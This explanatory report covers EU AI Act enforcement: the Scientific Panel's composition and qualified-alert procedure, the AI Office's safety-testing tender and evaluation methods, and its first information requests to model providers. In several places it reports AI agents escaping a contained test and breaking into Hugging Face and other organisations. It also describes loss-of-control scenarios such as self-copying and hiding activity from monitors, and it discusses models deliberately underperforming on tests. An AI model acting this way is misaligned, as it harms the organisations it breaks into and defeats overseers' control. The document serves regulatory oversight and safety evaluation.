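The panel advises the AI Office and sends it formal warnings called qualified alerts. It can also help national authorities supervise AI systems. Authorities send their requests for help to the AI Office, which has two weeks to decide whether the help is necessary and proportionate, and must give reasons if it refuses. This help could be most useful to authorities with few technical staff.

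### Who can be a member

The Commission appoints up to 60 experts for renewable two-year terms. They serve in a personal capacity, so they cannot send a colleague in their place. At least four-fifths must be nationals of the EU or of Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, the other countries in the European Economic Area. Each of these 30 countries should have at least one member and cannot have more than three. The Commission can leave a country out if none of its applicants meets the criteria, or if the quota would leave gaps in the panel's expertise. It must prefer the candidate from the under-represented gender when two are equally qualified.

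The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) required candidates to have expertise in at least one of eight fields, including model evaluation, risk assessment, cyberattacks, the security of AI companies and the measurement of training compute. Candidates also needed a doctorate or equivalent experience.

During their term, members cannot work for or have a contract with a provider of AI systems or GPAI models if this could affect their independence. The ban does not cover past work, but members must declare jobs, consultancy, advisory posts and research funding from the previous five years, as well as current investments above a set amount. They must also disclose relevant interests of their spouse, children and parents. The Commission publishes the declarations, and members must update them when their circumstances change.

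Taken literally, the ban on employment could exclude most academics. The Act's definition of a provider (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) includes public bodies that develop an AI system and put it into service under their own name. A university that builds a chatbot for its students could therefore be a provider, and its professors would then be employees of a provider. Most panel members work in academia, so the Commission presumably applies the ban only to ties that could influence an expert's judgement.

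### The first 60 members

Applications to join the Scientific Panel closed on 14 September 2025, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025). The Commission announced the panel's 60 members more than eight months later, on 1 June 2026. By then, GPAI providers had been subject to duties for ten months, and the Commission was due to gain the power to enforce them in two months.

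The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. Ó hÉigeartaigh is a professor at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. The University of Cambridge reported that two current and two former colleagues from the centre also joined the panel. Yoshua Bengio, who helped write the Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice, is also a member.

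The panel members' fields vary widely. Walter Quattrociocchi of Sapienza University in Rome studies disinformation and polarisation online, and Alessandro Abate is professor of verification and control at Oxford, according to Key4biz's *I nuovi esperti UE per governare l'AI*. Members from outside academia work in independent research, civil society or organisations linked to the public sector.

The European Commission lists each panel member's nationality. Forty-nine come from the EU, Norway or Iceland, one more than the minimum. The other 11 are two Americans, two Britons, two Canadians and one national each of Australia, China, Egypt, Switzerland and Ukraine. Every EU country has at least one panel member, but Liechtenstein has none.

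### Do the rules keep good experts out?

In *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025), Kai Zenner, an adviser to a member of the European Parliament, objected to the nationality rules before the Commission made its choice. He wrote that national governments had pressed the Commission to include quotas, which they could do because the regulation needed their approval. Because advanced AI is a young field, he doubted that countries as small as Malta or Cyprus would all have an expert ready for the job.

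Zenner wanted the Commission to use its exception to the quotas and choose specialists with direct experience testing GPAI models. He argued that earlier EU expert groups had consisted of AI generalists, with mixed results. He also asked for members in their twenties and thirties who would do much of the work themselves.

The quotas probably affected the outcome. A panel of 60 can have at most 12 members from outside the EEA, and the Commission appointed 11. Seven countries (Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden) reached the limit of three, so the Commission could not have appointed a fourth national from any of them, however well qualified. Outsiders don't know who the hundreds of applicants were, so they cannot tell whether the quotas excluded stronger candidates.

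The rules apply to nationality rather than place of work, which makes them less restrictive than they look. Of the three Italians, only Quattrociocchi works in Italy. Abate is at Oxford, and Lorenzo Pacchiardi is at Cambridge. A small country's seat can likewise go to a national who has moved to a leading research group abroad.

The regulation's stated reason for the quotas is fair geographical representation. Quattrociocchi gave a more strategic reason, telling Key4biz that the panel was meant to put Europe's scientific capacity to use. Another argument is practical. The European Commission's *Recital 151* links the panel to strengthening national authorities, which may find it easier to work with an expert who knows their country. None of these reasons would justify appointing a weak candidate, but the exception exists for that situation.

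The conflict-of-interest rules pose a different problem because, as Zenner points out, the best AI researchers often have some connection to industry, such as a research grant or a red-teaming contract. He considers this acceptable if enough members have no such ties and the panel as a whole is impartial. The regulation is stricter about current contracts. A researcher who tests unreleased models under a personal contract with a developer would probably have to give up that work to join the panel, and could then lose early access to the models.

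The regulation justifies the ban by the need for people to trust the panel's work. This seems right for current contracts, because a vote by the panel can lead to an investigation of the company concerned. Experts can still bring knowledge of the industry from earlier jobs. The ban applies to the expert personally, so it may not exclude an employee of an evaluation organisation that has developers as clients. Such a member should stay out of any discussion of a client's model, and the panel's secretariat must identify and manage these conflicts.

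### How an alert works

The European Commission's *Article 90* allows the panel to send a qualified alert if it has "reason to suspect" one of two things:

- a GPAI model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level;
- a GPAI model meets the conditions in Article 51 for classification as a model with systemic risk.

The panel does not need proof to raise an alert. It could use the first ground if someone published a reliable way to make a widely used model help with cyberattacks. It could use the second for a model whose provider never notified the Commission, or for one below the compute threshold that performs as well as the leading models.

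An alert must give the provider's point of contact, describe the relevant facts and explain the panel's reasons, according to ai-act-law.eu. It also needs the support of a simple majority of all members, at least 31 of the 60, so 30 votes in favour would not be enough even if only 45 members voted. However, the panel's rules of procedure must provide for a "silence procedure", in which members who do not object normally count as agreeing. If the panel used it for alerts, absent members could help an alert to pass.

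The panel sends the alert through a secure interface and can correct or withdraw it the same way. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide what to do, starting when the alert is complete. If the Office asks for more information, the alert counts as incomplete until the panel supplies it.

The Office can respond by using its powers in Articles 91 to 93 to request information, evaluate the model and require the provider to take measures. It must first inform the AI Board, on which national governments sit. Three panel members then advise the Commission on the measures. The Commission can also designate the model, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains. If the Office decides not to use these powers, it closes the alert.

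Recital 163 describes alerts as triggering follow-ups such as investigations, but Article 90 says only that the Commission "may" use its powers. The regulation also does not require the Office to explain why it closed an alert. It does require the Office to give reasons for refusing to request information for the panel, even though such a request needs the support of only 20 members.

### An invented alert

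Take the smaller of the two invented models from the section on systemic risk. Its training compute is below the threshold, so its developer had no reason to notify the Commission. Suppose the developer has published the parameters, so that anyone can download the model. A panel member who studies cybersecurity at a university tests it and finds that it can discover software flaws about as well as the leading models. The case might then develop as follows:

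| Date in 2027 | What happens |
|---|---|
| 3 May | The member gets the result and informs the chair |
| 24 May | Two other members have repeated the test, and the three finish a draft alert |
| 7 June | 34 of the 60 members vote for the alert |
| 8 June | The panel sends it to the AI Office |
| 11 June | The Office asks for the full test records |
| 18 June | The panel supplies them, which completes the alert |
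| 2 July | The Office must have made its decision |

The member can begin without permission, as any member can when preparing an alert. The three choose the second ground because they have evidence that the model is unusually capable but no evidence of a particular attack. In the alert, they compare the model's results with those of the leading models and explain why its training compute understates its abilities.

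The AI Office's deadline would have been 22 June if it had not asked for the test records. On 2 July it informs the Board and decides to request the developer's own test results. If these confirm the panel's findings, the Commission can designate the model. The Office could also close the alert, for instance because the tests cover only one narrow skill. The panel could then gather more evidence and vote again.

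Sixty days pass between the first result and the decision, and designation would take longer still. Neither step can retrieve copies that people have already downloaded. The panel could shorten its part, since the regulation sets no minimum time for drafting or voting. In an emergency, the member could telephone the AI Office, which does not need an alert to open a case.

### What the panel has done

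No qualified alert was publicly known by early December 2026, but the panel may have sent one that was not made public. The regulation requires the secretariat to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, apart from confidential material, but does not specifically mention alerts.

The panel held its first regular meeting online in summer 2026. On 9 October it had a special meeting with Commission Executive Vice-President Virkkunen about incidents in which developers had lost control of their models. The members also discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors, and "monitorability", or how well people can follow what a model is doing and why.

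After that meeting, the panel contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic for information about such incidents, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. This is the clearest sign so far that the panel can influence enforcement, but how much it did so is hard to judge because the Commission's account does not distinguish the panel's questions from the Office's.

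The second regular meeting took place in Brussels and online on 23 November, and was the first at which members met in person. The AI Office told them about its first enforcement actions and the areas in which it needed scientific advice, and invited them to propose topics of their own. They then discussed the scope of their first work on five subjects:

- evaluations;
- cyber risk;
- harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks;
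- CBRN risks;
- loss of control.

The panel was therefore still defining its first projects when almost a quarter of its two-year term had passed. It had responded faster to the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, where the AI Office had a specific need for its advice.

### Can the panel see a risk before the AI Office?

Those incidents suggest that the AI Office will usually be the first to learn of problems inside a company. At the end of July, officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their models' attacks on other organisations before the public knew (The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The panel's special meeting took place ten weeks later. This pattern is likely to continue because signatories of the Code send their Model Reports and incident reports to the AI Office.

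Panel members have no automatic right to read these reports or to test unreleased models. To obtain a company's documents, the panel must go through several steps:

1. The Commission appoints a member as rapporteur, to lead work on a particular task.
2. At least 20 members authorise the rapporteur to ask for the documents.
3. The rapporteur shows that the task is impossible without them and that the request goes no further than necessary.
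4. The AI Office decides within two weeks of receiving the complete request whether to prepare a formal request to the company.

Even if the request succeeds, only the rapporteur and the other members assigned to the task, normally two, can see the documents, and only for a limited time. If the documents reveal a danger, an alert still needs 31 votes, so at least 28 members would have to support it without having seen the main evidence.

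Confidentiality and security are good reasons not to send every Model Report to every panel member, but they are less persuasive as reasons to give no member regular access. The reports may contain trade secrets or details that would help an attacker, and they would be hard to protect from theft if 60 people at dozens of institutions had copies. The European Commission also allows the AI Office to refuse access if it foresees a security risk.

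Members' time is another constraint. Most have academic jobs, and the Commission pays them only for tasks the AI Office requested. It can reimburse travel, but the three members in the invented case would have spent several weeks testing the model and drafting the alert without pay. The AI Office can therefore encourage work on the questions it considers important, but members who suspect it has missed something must investigate in their own time.

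The panel also depends on the AI Office for its secretariat, which the Office runs jointly with the Joint Research Centre. The secretariat must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. This dependence could be awkward if members wanted to send an alert because they thought the Office had reacted too slowly.

The rules give the panel some protection. The Office cannot stop members from preparing an alert or voting for one, and Article 68 forbids them to take instructions from anyone, as artificialintelligenceact.eu notes. The Office must also report regularly to the AI Board on the panel's requests for company documents and how it decides them, so national governments could see if it kept refusing.

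The panel has a better chance of being the first to identify risks that do not appear in company reports. Its members can test open models themselves, and as researchers they may hear early about a new way to bypass safeguards. They may also recognise the significance of something the AI Office has already read, such as a sign that a model deliberately underperformed in a test. If at least three members want a hearing with outside experts or companies, the chair can ask the secretariat to arrange one.

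An alert can be useful even when the AI Office already knows about a risk, because the Office must decide within two weeks what to do about a complete alert but can leave ordinary advice unanswered.

For closed models, the simplest improvement would be to give a few panel members standing access to Model Reports under the existing confidentiality rules. They could then look for warning signs without knowing in advance which document to request. The Commission would probably have to amend the regulation first, which currently ties access to a specific task.

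## Technical safety research that the AI Office pays for or organises

Most members of the Scientific Panel have other jobs, and few could spend months building a new test for the AI Office. The Office hires contractors for that kind of work. The best-documented example is a tender called "Technical Assistance for AI Safety" (reference EC-CNECT/2025/OP/0032), worth €9,080,000 according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*.

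The Commission divided the tender into six lots that organisations could bid for separately. Five lots each cover one kind of risk. The sixth pays for software to test AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer over many steps.

### Who won the contracts

The Commission published the tender on 10 July 2025 and accepted bids until 25 August, according to licitatia.ro's *ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE ACT* (2025), a Romanian listing of public contracts. Bidders had about six and a half weeks, although the AI Office had announced its plans in the spring. licitatia.ro gives a slightly higher value of €9.33 million, but the six lots add up to the lower figure. Werner's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025) reports that the money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology.

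FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, leads the group that won the CBRN lot, as it announced in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). Its partners are SecureBio and SaferAI, which works on AI governance and risk modelling. The subcontractors are GovAI for threat modelling, Nemesys Insights for knowledge of CBRN threats, and Equistamp for building the evaluations. The contract lasts three years.

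The consultancy Technopolis Group won the lot on sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination and damage to democratic processes, which arise from how people and institutions use a model on a large scale. Technopolis works with the Dutch research organisation TNO, Algorithm Audit, WIK-Consult, Spark, and academics from Leiden and Oxford. The project began in January 2026 and runs to the end of 2028, according to Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026).

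FAR.AI is also a subcontractor for red-teaming on the harmful manipulation lot. By early December 2026, no announcement had surfaced from that lot's lead contractor, or from the winners of the lots on cyber offence, loss of control and agent software.

| Lot | Planned value | Average per year over three years | Known contractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. CBRN | €1.8 million | €0.60 million | FAR.AI, SecureBio, SaferAI and three subcontractors |
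| 2. Cyber offence | €2 million | €0.67 million | None |
| 3. Loss of control | €1.8 million | €0.60 million | None |
| 4. Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | €0.40 million | FAR.AI, as a subcontractor |
| 5. Sociotechnical risks | €1.2 million | €0.40 million | Technopolis Group and partners |
| 6. Software for testing agents | €1.08 million | €0.36 million | None |

The contractors on the sociotechnical lot had about seven months before the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026. Their contract runs for 29 months after that date, so the AI Office may have to judge some models before the tools for judging them are ready.

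The weight a buyer gives to price can decide who wins a contract like these. The Commission's short notice describes the tasks but not the weights. When the UK's AI Security Institute looked for a partner to evaluate cyber and autonomous capabilities in 2025, price counted for 20% of the score and social value for 10%, according to Find Tender's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*. The remaining 70% was for technical quality.

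The weight given to price can decide who wins a contract. Suppose a group of specialists bids €1.8 million and scores 90 out of 100 for quality, while a general consultancy bids €1.2 million and scores 70. The cheaper bid gets 100 for price, and the other gets proportionally less, in this case 67. The specialists win by 85 points to 76 if price counts for 20% of the total score, but the consultancy wins by 82 to 81 if it counts for 40%.

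### What the contractors must deliver

The five risk lots have similar tasks, although their scope varies. According to the European Commission's *ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE ACT*, the contractors must

- hold several risk-modelling workshops with the AI Office, which produce a risk model, scenarios and thresholds;
- develop new evaluation tools that are private to the Commission;
- fit existing public evaluations into the same framework;
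- write a reference procedure and a reporting template for assessing risks with these evaluations;
- carry out complex evaluations on request, such as red-teaming and uplift studies;
- brief the AI Office regularly on new models, incidents, safeguards and ways of drawing out a model's abilities.

The workshops come first because a test score means little until someone has decided what kind of harm it relates to. A loss-of-control scenario might describe an agent that copies itself to a computer outside the company. The contractors could then test each ability the agent would need, such as escaping its test environment and hiding its activity from the people monitoring it.

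The thresholds matter most for the AI Office's independence, because the workshops are its best chance to form its own view of where the limits should be instead of relying on companies' own tiers. The workshops also let the Office compare companies that describe their tiers in different terms.

The reference procedure lets the Office compare results for this year's models with those for next year's, if every assessment follows the same steps and records the same settings.

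Technopolis Group describes its tasks similarly but adds a "technical compliance toolkit". Its lot, which covers sociotechnical risks, is the only one of the five outside the four risks that the Code requires companies to assess. The AI Office may therefore receive fewer company results on sociotechnical risks and depend more on its contractors for evidence.

The sixth lot supports the other five. It covers software, help with cloud computing and a method for running many kinds of tests, especially complex tasks for agents. A written exam needs only questions and a way to mark the answers, but to test an agent the contractors need a simulated computer with files, programs and perhaps other users, and a record of everything the agent does. They also need to keep the agent inside the simulation, as the attacks on real websites in 2026 showed.

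### From a scenario to a decision

In an invented example from the CBRN lot, the AI Office and its contractors hold a workshop with biologists, security specialists and test designers. They choose a scenario in which someone with a biology degree but little laboratory experience tries to cause an outbreak with a model's help. They divide the attempt into broad stages and ask where such people usually fail. Help with a stage that most of them could manage alone would add little risk, so the group concentrates on practical laboratory skill.

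The group then has to decide how much help is too much. Suppose it estimates that such an attempt would succeed once in 1,000 tries without a model, and decides that any model that raises the chance to 3 in 1,000 needs much stronger safeguards. Nobody can measure those chances directly, so the contractors need a measurable substitute.

The group runs an uplift study in which novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks, some with a model's help and some without. It also writes 200 questions about practical laboratory problems and tests the same models on them. The models that roughly triple the novices' success rate are the ones that answer at least 40% of the questions correctly, so the group adopts 40% as its threshold.

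Human experts also answer the questions. If specialists often get a question wrong, it may be badly written or the official answer may be mistaken. The Office can also judge a model's score by comparing it with the experts' scores. SecureBio (2026) lists such comparisons among its tasks, along with quality control and new tests for threats that existing tests do not cover.

The contractors now test the larger model from the earlier example, and it scores 44%. With only 200 questions, the result has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points:

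margin of error ≈ 2 × √(0.44 × 0.56 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.07

The model's true score could be anywhere from 37% to 51%, so it is probably above the threshold, but the Office cannot be sure. To halve the margin of error, the contractors would need about 800 questions, and specialists would have to write and check each one.

The Office can also consult the company's Model Report. The model scored 38% on the company's own laboratory test, which was enough for the company to apply its second-tier safeguards. The two scores come from different questions, so the six-point gap means little. It is more useful to test whether the safeguards work, so a red team uses the ordinary product with its safeguards on and tries to get the kind of help they should block.

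If it succeeds in 5 of 50 attempts but the company's report describes the safeguards as highly reliable, the Office could ask the company for an explanation, carry out a deeper evaluation or, in a serious case, start the process that leads to an order. The Commission makes the decision, using evidence from the contractors.

The weakest step in this chain is estimating the chance of a real attack from a test score. This step depends on a study of novices doing harmless tasks and on estimates by a small group of experts. The Office should therefore record how much the experts disagreed, and treat a result near the threshold as a reason to investigate further.

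### How far the money goes

The tender provides about €0.5 million per lot a year if the money is spread evenly over six lots and three years. The CBRN lot gets €0.6 million a year. If its six organisations shared that equally, each would get €100,000 a year, roughly the cost of one experienced researcher.

This is enough to develop some good tests, but not to pay for regular, thorough testing of every model. Suppose 30 models are above the compute threshold and the contractors test each one for all five risks once a year, making 150 assessments. The five risk lots together have about €2.7 million a year, or less than €18,000 per assessment, even if the contractors spend nothing on workshops, new tools or briefings. That might pay one consultant for the Code's 20 business days.

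The UK's AI Security Institute, which also tests advanced models for a government, works on a larger scale. It began in 2023 as a taskforce with initial funding of £100 million, more than ten times the value of the EU tender. The two sums cover different things, because the British money also paid for the institute's own staff and research. Individual contracts are easier to compare:

- The institute awarded a £2.3 million contract to run a fund for outside evaluations from October 2024 to March 2025, according to Contracts Finder (2025), a UK government register. That is about €2.7 million in just over five months, whereas all six EU lots together have about €3 million a year.
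- Cyber evaluation and advice cost it £293,151 for 12 weeks in early 2024, according to Contracts Finder (2024). A full year at that rate would cost about €1.5 million, more than twice the annual value of the EU's cyber lot.
- A review of the institute's own methods for assessing risk cost about £64,000, according to Find Tender's *Justification*. A similar review would use up about an eighth of what the CBRN lot has for a year.

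The tender is only part of what the AI Office can draw on, so these comparisons understate its resources. The Office has its own safety staff, developers have to pay for most of the testing of their models, and many public evaluations are free to use. A test is also much cheaper to repeat than to develop. The contractors will probably achieve most if they build a few tests that the Office can run itself on each new model, and save the expensive studies for models close to a threshold.

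### Research outside the tender

The AI Office can learn from outside experts through workshops, without hiring them. Its Network of Evaluators, which brings together specialists in testing models, held workshops in December 2024 and April 2025, before the Code of Practice was final. The Office has since used the same approach for more specific problems, such as how to score external evaluators. Workshops are cheap and can involve far more people than a contract can. However, participants choose what to share, and those who work for developers may be unable to discuss their most important results.

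In July 2026 the Office also appointed Alessandro Abate, a professor at Oxford, as its Lead Scientific Adviser. According to the European Commission, he supports the Office's scientific work on GPAI models, including testing and evaluation as well as innovation and adoption. He earned his doctorate at Berkeley and later worked at Stanford, the research institute SRI International and TU Delft.

In verification, one of Abate's fields, researchers try to prove mathematically that a system will stay within certain limits, for example that a robot arm will never enter the space where people work. Nobody can yet do this for everything a large language model might write, but a specialist in verification is well placed to ask what a test has shown and what its designers have only assumed.

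The Commission had named Abate to the Scientific Panel only weeks earlier. If he is still a member, he should probably not vote on any alert that criticises the Office's scientific judgement.

Other EU bodies can help with testing. The Joint Research Centre, whose outside experts studied ways to classify models, does its own work on evaluation and runs the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, supports the Commission department that includes the AI Office. Agence Europe reported that Anthropic had offered ENISA access to its Mythos model. Such an offer may give EU experts earlier access to a model, but the developer decides whether to make it and on what terms.

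The EU can also fund safety research through grants, which are slower than the tender. In 2025, Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, invited proposals for methods of assessing the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. A contractor under the tender delivers what the Commission has ordered, whereas a grant holder proposes a project, usually owns the results and is expected to publish them. Grants therefore suit basic questions, such as how to detect that a model is deliberately underperforming, but work poorly for secret tests or answers that the Office needs within weeks.

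The AI Office also represents the EU in an international network of government AI institutes. Governments agreed at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to set up the network, and its members first met in San Francisco that November. They have since run joint tests, including a 2025 test of AI agents in which the Commission took part. When institutes test the same model in different countries and languages, they can find out whether a result depends on one team's methods.

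Shared contractors create a less formal link between governments. SecureBio won a contract for biological evaluations from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation before it joined the CBRN group. The EU benefits from that experience and may avoid repeating mistakes from that work. But if several governments rely on the same few specialists, their tests may all miss the same risks, and agreement between the results will be less reassuring than it seems.

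### Secret tests and published tests

The contractors must develop tools private to the Commission and also use public tests. SecureBio will do both by adding its existing Virology Capabilities Test to the Commission's framework and developing new evaluations to fill the gaps.

The usual argument for keeping tests secret is that a model may have been trained on published ones. Suppose a model could answer 35% of a test's 200 questions by its own ability, but has memorised the answers to 60 of them. It would get those 60 right and about 49 of the other 140, for a score of almost 55%. If the AI Office used a threshold of 40%, it would conclude that the model was dangerous when it might not be.

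Developers have the opposite incentive. They want a low score on a test of dangerous abilities, and could get one by training the model to refuse the published questions or by removing closely related material from its training data. But someone who asked for the same help in different words might still get it. A developer could lower its score in these ways without meaning to cheat, by using the published test to improve its safeguards. Questions the developer has never seen are a better check on whether the safeguards work more generally.

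CBRN tests have a further reason for secrecy, since detailed questions and answers could themselves help an attacker.

Secrecy also prevents outside scientists from checking the test for wrong answers, ambiguous questions or a poor match with the danger it is meant to measure. In a test with 200 questions, ten wrong answers in the official key could change a model's score by up to five percentage points, enough to move it across a threshold. If a company faces an order or a fine because of its score and the Commission refuses to show it the evidence, the company can argue that it has no fair chance to defend itself.

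A secret test can also lose its secrecy through use, because a company may store any questions the contractors send through its ordinary online service. The AI Office would need the same guarantee against this that the Code gives external evaluators. Otherwise it should treat every question it has used as partly exposed and replace some each year. The contracts end in 2028, so someone else will have to pay for replacements after that.

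The best arrangement is probably a mixture of the two. The AI Office could publish the method, the experts' scores and a few safe sample questions, but keep the main set of questions secret. A small group of Scientific Panel members without ties to developers could check the full set under confidentiality rules. The Office could also run a published test of the same skill alongside the secret one. A large difference between a model's scores on the two tests would suggest that its developer had trained on the published test, or that one of the tests was faulty.

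### Contractors with other clients and causes

The organisations that know most about testing AI models often work with the companies that make them. SecureBio, for example, tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI and is also helping to build tests that the AI Office could use to check OpenAI's claims. This gives the Office access to people with recent experience of the most capable models, but SecureBio depends on OpenAI for access to its models and on the Commission for income.

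The contractor might reveal something about the secret test, even by accident, because its staff use the same ideas when they work for a developer. It might also hesitate to design a test that would embarrass a client. There is no evidence that SecureBio has done either. It had publicly disclosed that it got less time than OpenAI had agreed to, which an evaluator afraid of embarrassing a client would have avoided.

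EU procurement rules allow the Commission to reject a bidder whose other interests could affect its work, but applying them strictly would leave very few specialists to choose from. The Commission could instead require contractors to use separate teams for the Office and for developers, ask them to disclose which developers are their clients, and make sure that nobody evaluates a model for the Office after being paid to test it for the developer. The last rule is easier for a group of six organisations to follow than for a single one, because a partner without that conflict can take over.

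Other conflicts of interest don't involve developers' money. SaferAI argues publicly for stronger rules on AI companies, and GovAI studies how governments should regulate advanced AI. A company that disliked a threshold could claim that campaigners had chosen it. Technopolis Group helped the AI Office prepare the Code of Practice and is now developing tools to help enforce the Act. That experience should be useful, but the firm may be slow to notice weaknesses in the Code it helped produce.

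Someone's policy views do not make their test results wrong, and others can check those results if the method is clear. Policy views matter more in the workshops, where people have to decide how much risk is too much. Better testing cannot settle that decision, because it involves values as well as evidence. The AI Office should therefore invite people with different views to the workshops, set the thresholds itself and be ready to defend them to companies and the public.

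## Asking providers for information, and the first requests

Tests can reveal what a model can do, but not how well its developer protects the parameters, how often its agents have escaped from a test, or what the developer changed afterwards. The AI Office has to ask the developer about these, and it first needs some sign that there is something to ask about.

### How the AI Office hears of a problem

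*Article 89* of the Act lets the AI Office take the actions it needs to monitor whether GPAI providers comply with the Act and follow approved codes of practice. Much of this monitoring is informal. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes technical dialogues with providers as the Office's first choice for checking compliance. The Office expected to continue and probably intensify these dialogues after August 2026, and to use its formal powers where the dialogues were not enough.

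In a dialogue, the company largely decides what to mention, so the Office also needs to hear from other people. It has three channels for this:

| Channel | Who can use it | Subject | Anonymous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downstream complaints | Companies that build AI systems on a GPAI model | The model provider's duties under Articles 53 to 55 | No |
| Complaint Tool | Any person or organisation | AI systems that the AI Office supervises | No |
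| Whistleblower Tool | People with a professional link to a provider | GPAI models, and AI systems that the AI Office supervises | If they wish |

If the model-maker in the invented case refused to give the Lyon firm the information it needs to document its recruitment tool, the firm could complain through the first channel. The complaint must name the model-maker's point of contact, describe the facts, cite the relevant provisions and explain why the firm suspects an infringement. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) also encourages supporting documents, so the firm should attach its request and the refusal.

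The Commission treats complaints confidentially, but the provider may guess who complained if only one customer has asked for that information. A small firm that depends on a single provider may prefer not to complain.

Anyone can use the European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool*, but it doesn't cover the duties of model providers. If a model attacks a hospital's network, the hospital therefore can't formally complain about the model's provider unless the hospital also builds AI systems on that model. It can still write to the AI Office, which can start asking questions without a formal complaint.

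The whistleblower channel is the most promising source of information about serious problems, because employees may know about incidents that nobody outside has noticed. The Commission opened the channel at the end of November 2025 (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*) and listed it among its enforcement tools in summer 2026. Employees, contractors, shareholders and board members can all use it. The Office can ask them further questions through a secure inbox without learning who they are (European Commission, *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*).

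Legal protection against retaliation came later, on 2 August 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025). This protection comes from an EU directive and may do little for an employee in California. Anonymity matters more to such an employee, but it is hard to keep if only five people have seen the document that their report describes.

### What a request must state

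A request for information under Article 91 is usually the Commission's first formal step. According to Mondaq, each request must

- state its legal basis and purpose;
- specify the information that the Commission wants;
- set a deadline for the answer;
- warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

The Commission can ask for the documentation that providers must keep under Articles 53 and 55, and for any additional information it needs to judge whether they comply. It could therefore ask a provider for its test results and for internal records that the Code does not require providers to submit.

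A provider that ignores a request or gives a wrong, incomplete or misleading answer risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit once turnover passes €500 million, so a provider with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million.

The same maximum fine applies to breaches of the GPAI duties themselves, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes. Concealing a breach therefore doesn't lower the fine a company could face, and it gives the Commission a second reason to impose one.

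For the AI systems that the AI Office supervises, the law distinguishes two kinds of request. A company may decline to answer a "simple" request, but the Commission can fine it for an incorrect or misleading reply. The company must answer if the Commission makes the request by formal decision. Mondaq does not mention this distinction for GPAI models and describes requests to their providers as legally binding.

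The first requests to GPAI providers were headed "Simple request for information", according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers. The word "simple" may have led some recipients to think they could decline. That would probably have been a mistake, since Commission Vice-President Virkkunen had told Parliament in June that requests for information would "become mandatory" in August, as Agence Europe reported. The requests are not public, and no company is known to have tested this by refusing.

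### The first requests, in August 2026

Published accounts disagree about when the Commission sent the first requests. Mätzler gives 24 August, and Mondaq gives 29 August. The later date cannot be right for all of them, because Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, quoted a Commission spokesman on 26 August as saying that more than 30 companies had received requests. *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (AFP, 2026) reports that Virkkunen wrote about the requests on LinkedIn on the weekend of 29 and 30 August, which may explain the later date. The Commission's public statements do not seem to give a date, but 24 August fits the other evidence best.

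The requests covered two subjects. On safety and security, the Commission asked how developers protect their models and buildings, and how they would stop a person or another AI system from stealing a model. It also asked what access they give external evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) relays these details from the news outlet Euractiv. Virkkunen described the questions in similar terms in September, according to El Correo Gallego's *Europa ve "poco realista" la propuesta de Anthropic de un acuerdo global* (2026).

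The other subject was copyright and training data. Mondaq reports that these requests went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in the informal dialogues. The AI Office could see which companies had not published a summary, because the summaries have to be public. Some companies may have had a valid reason for not publishing one. For example, a company whose only model reached the market before 2 August 2025 has until August 2027 to do so.

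It is less clear who received the safety questions. Virkkunen first said they had not gone to every developer, because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some. On 14 October, according to The Straits Times' *AI worms, ‘major’ incident fears spur safety calls at industry summit*, she said the Commission had asked all major AI companies about their safety measures, and she repeated this in November. Perhaps the Commission sent more requests in between, or she was speaking loosely. Mätzler gives a third account, in which the additional questions on Article 55 were for providers of models with systemic risk. The Commission has not published a list of recipients.

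Virkkunen also told Portuguese journalists that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to have outside experts test them, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Her description goes further than the wording of Article 55, so the Commission will probably ask even companies that have not signed the Code about their external evaluators.

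### The Hugging Face incident and the questions that followed

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a contained environment during a test of their hacking abilities. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, without being instructed to. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had gained unauthorised access to three other organisations during tests.

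The Commission began with informal contacts. According to a Reuters report carried by ARY News, officials said on 31 July that both companies would send more information and that the Commission would see whether it needed to "follow up more formally". By mid-September its tone was sharper. A spokesman said it was high time providers got their most advanced models under control, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

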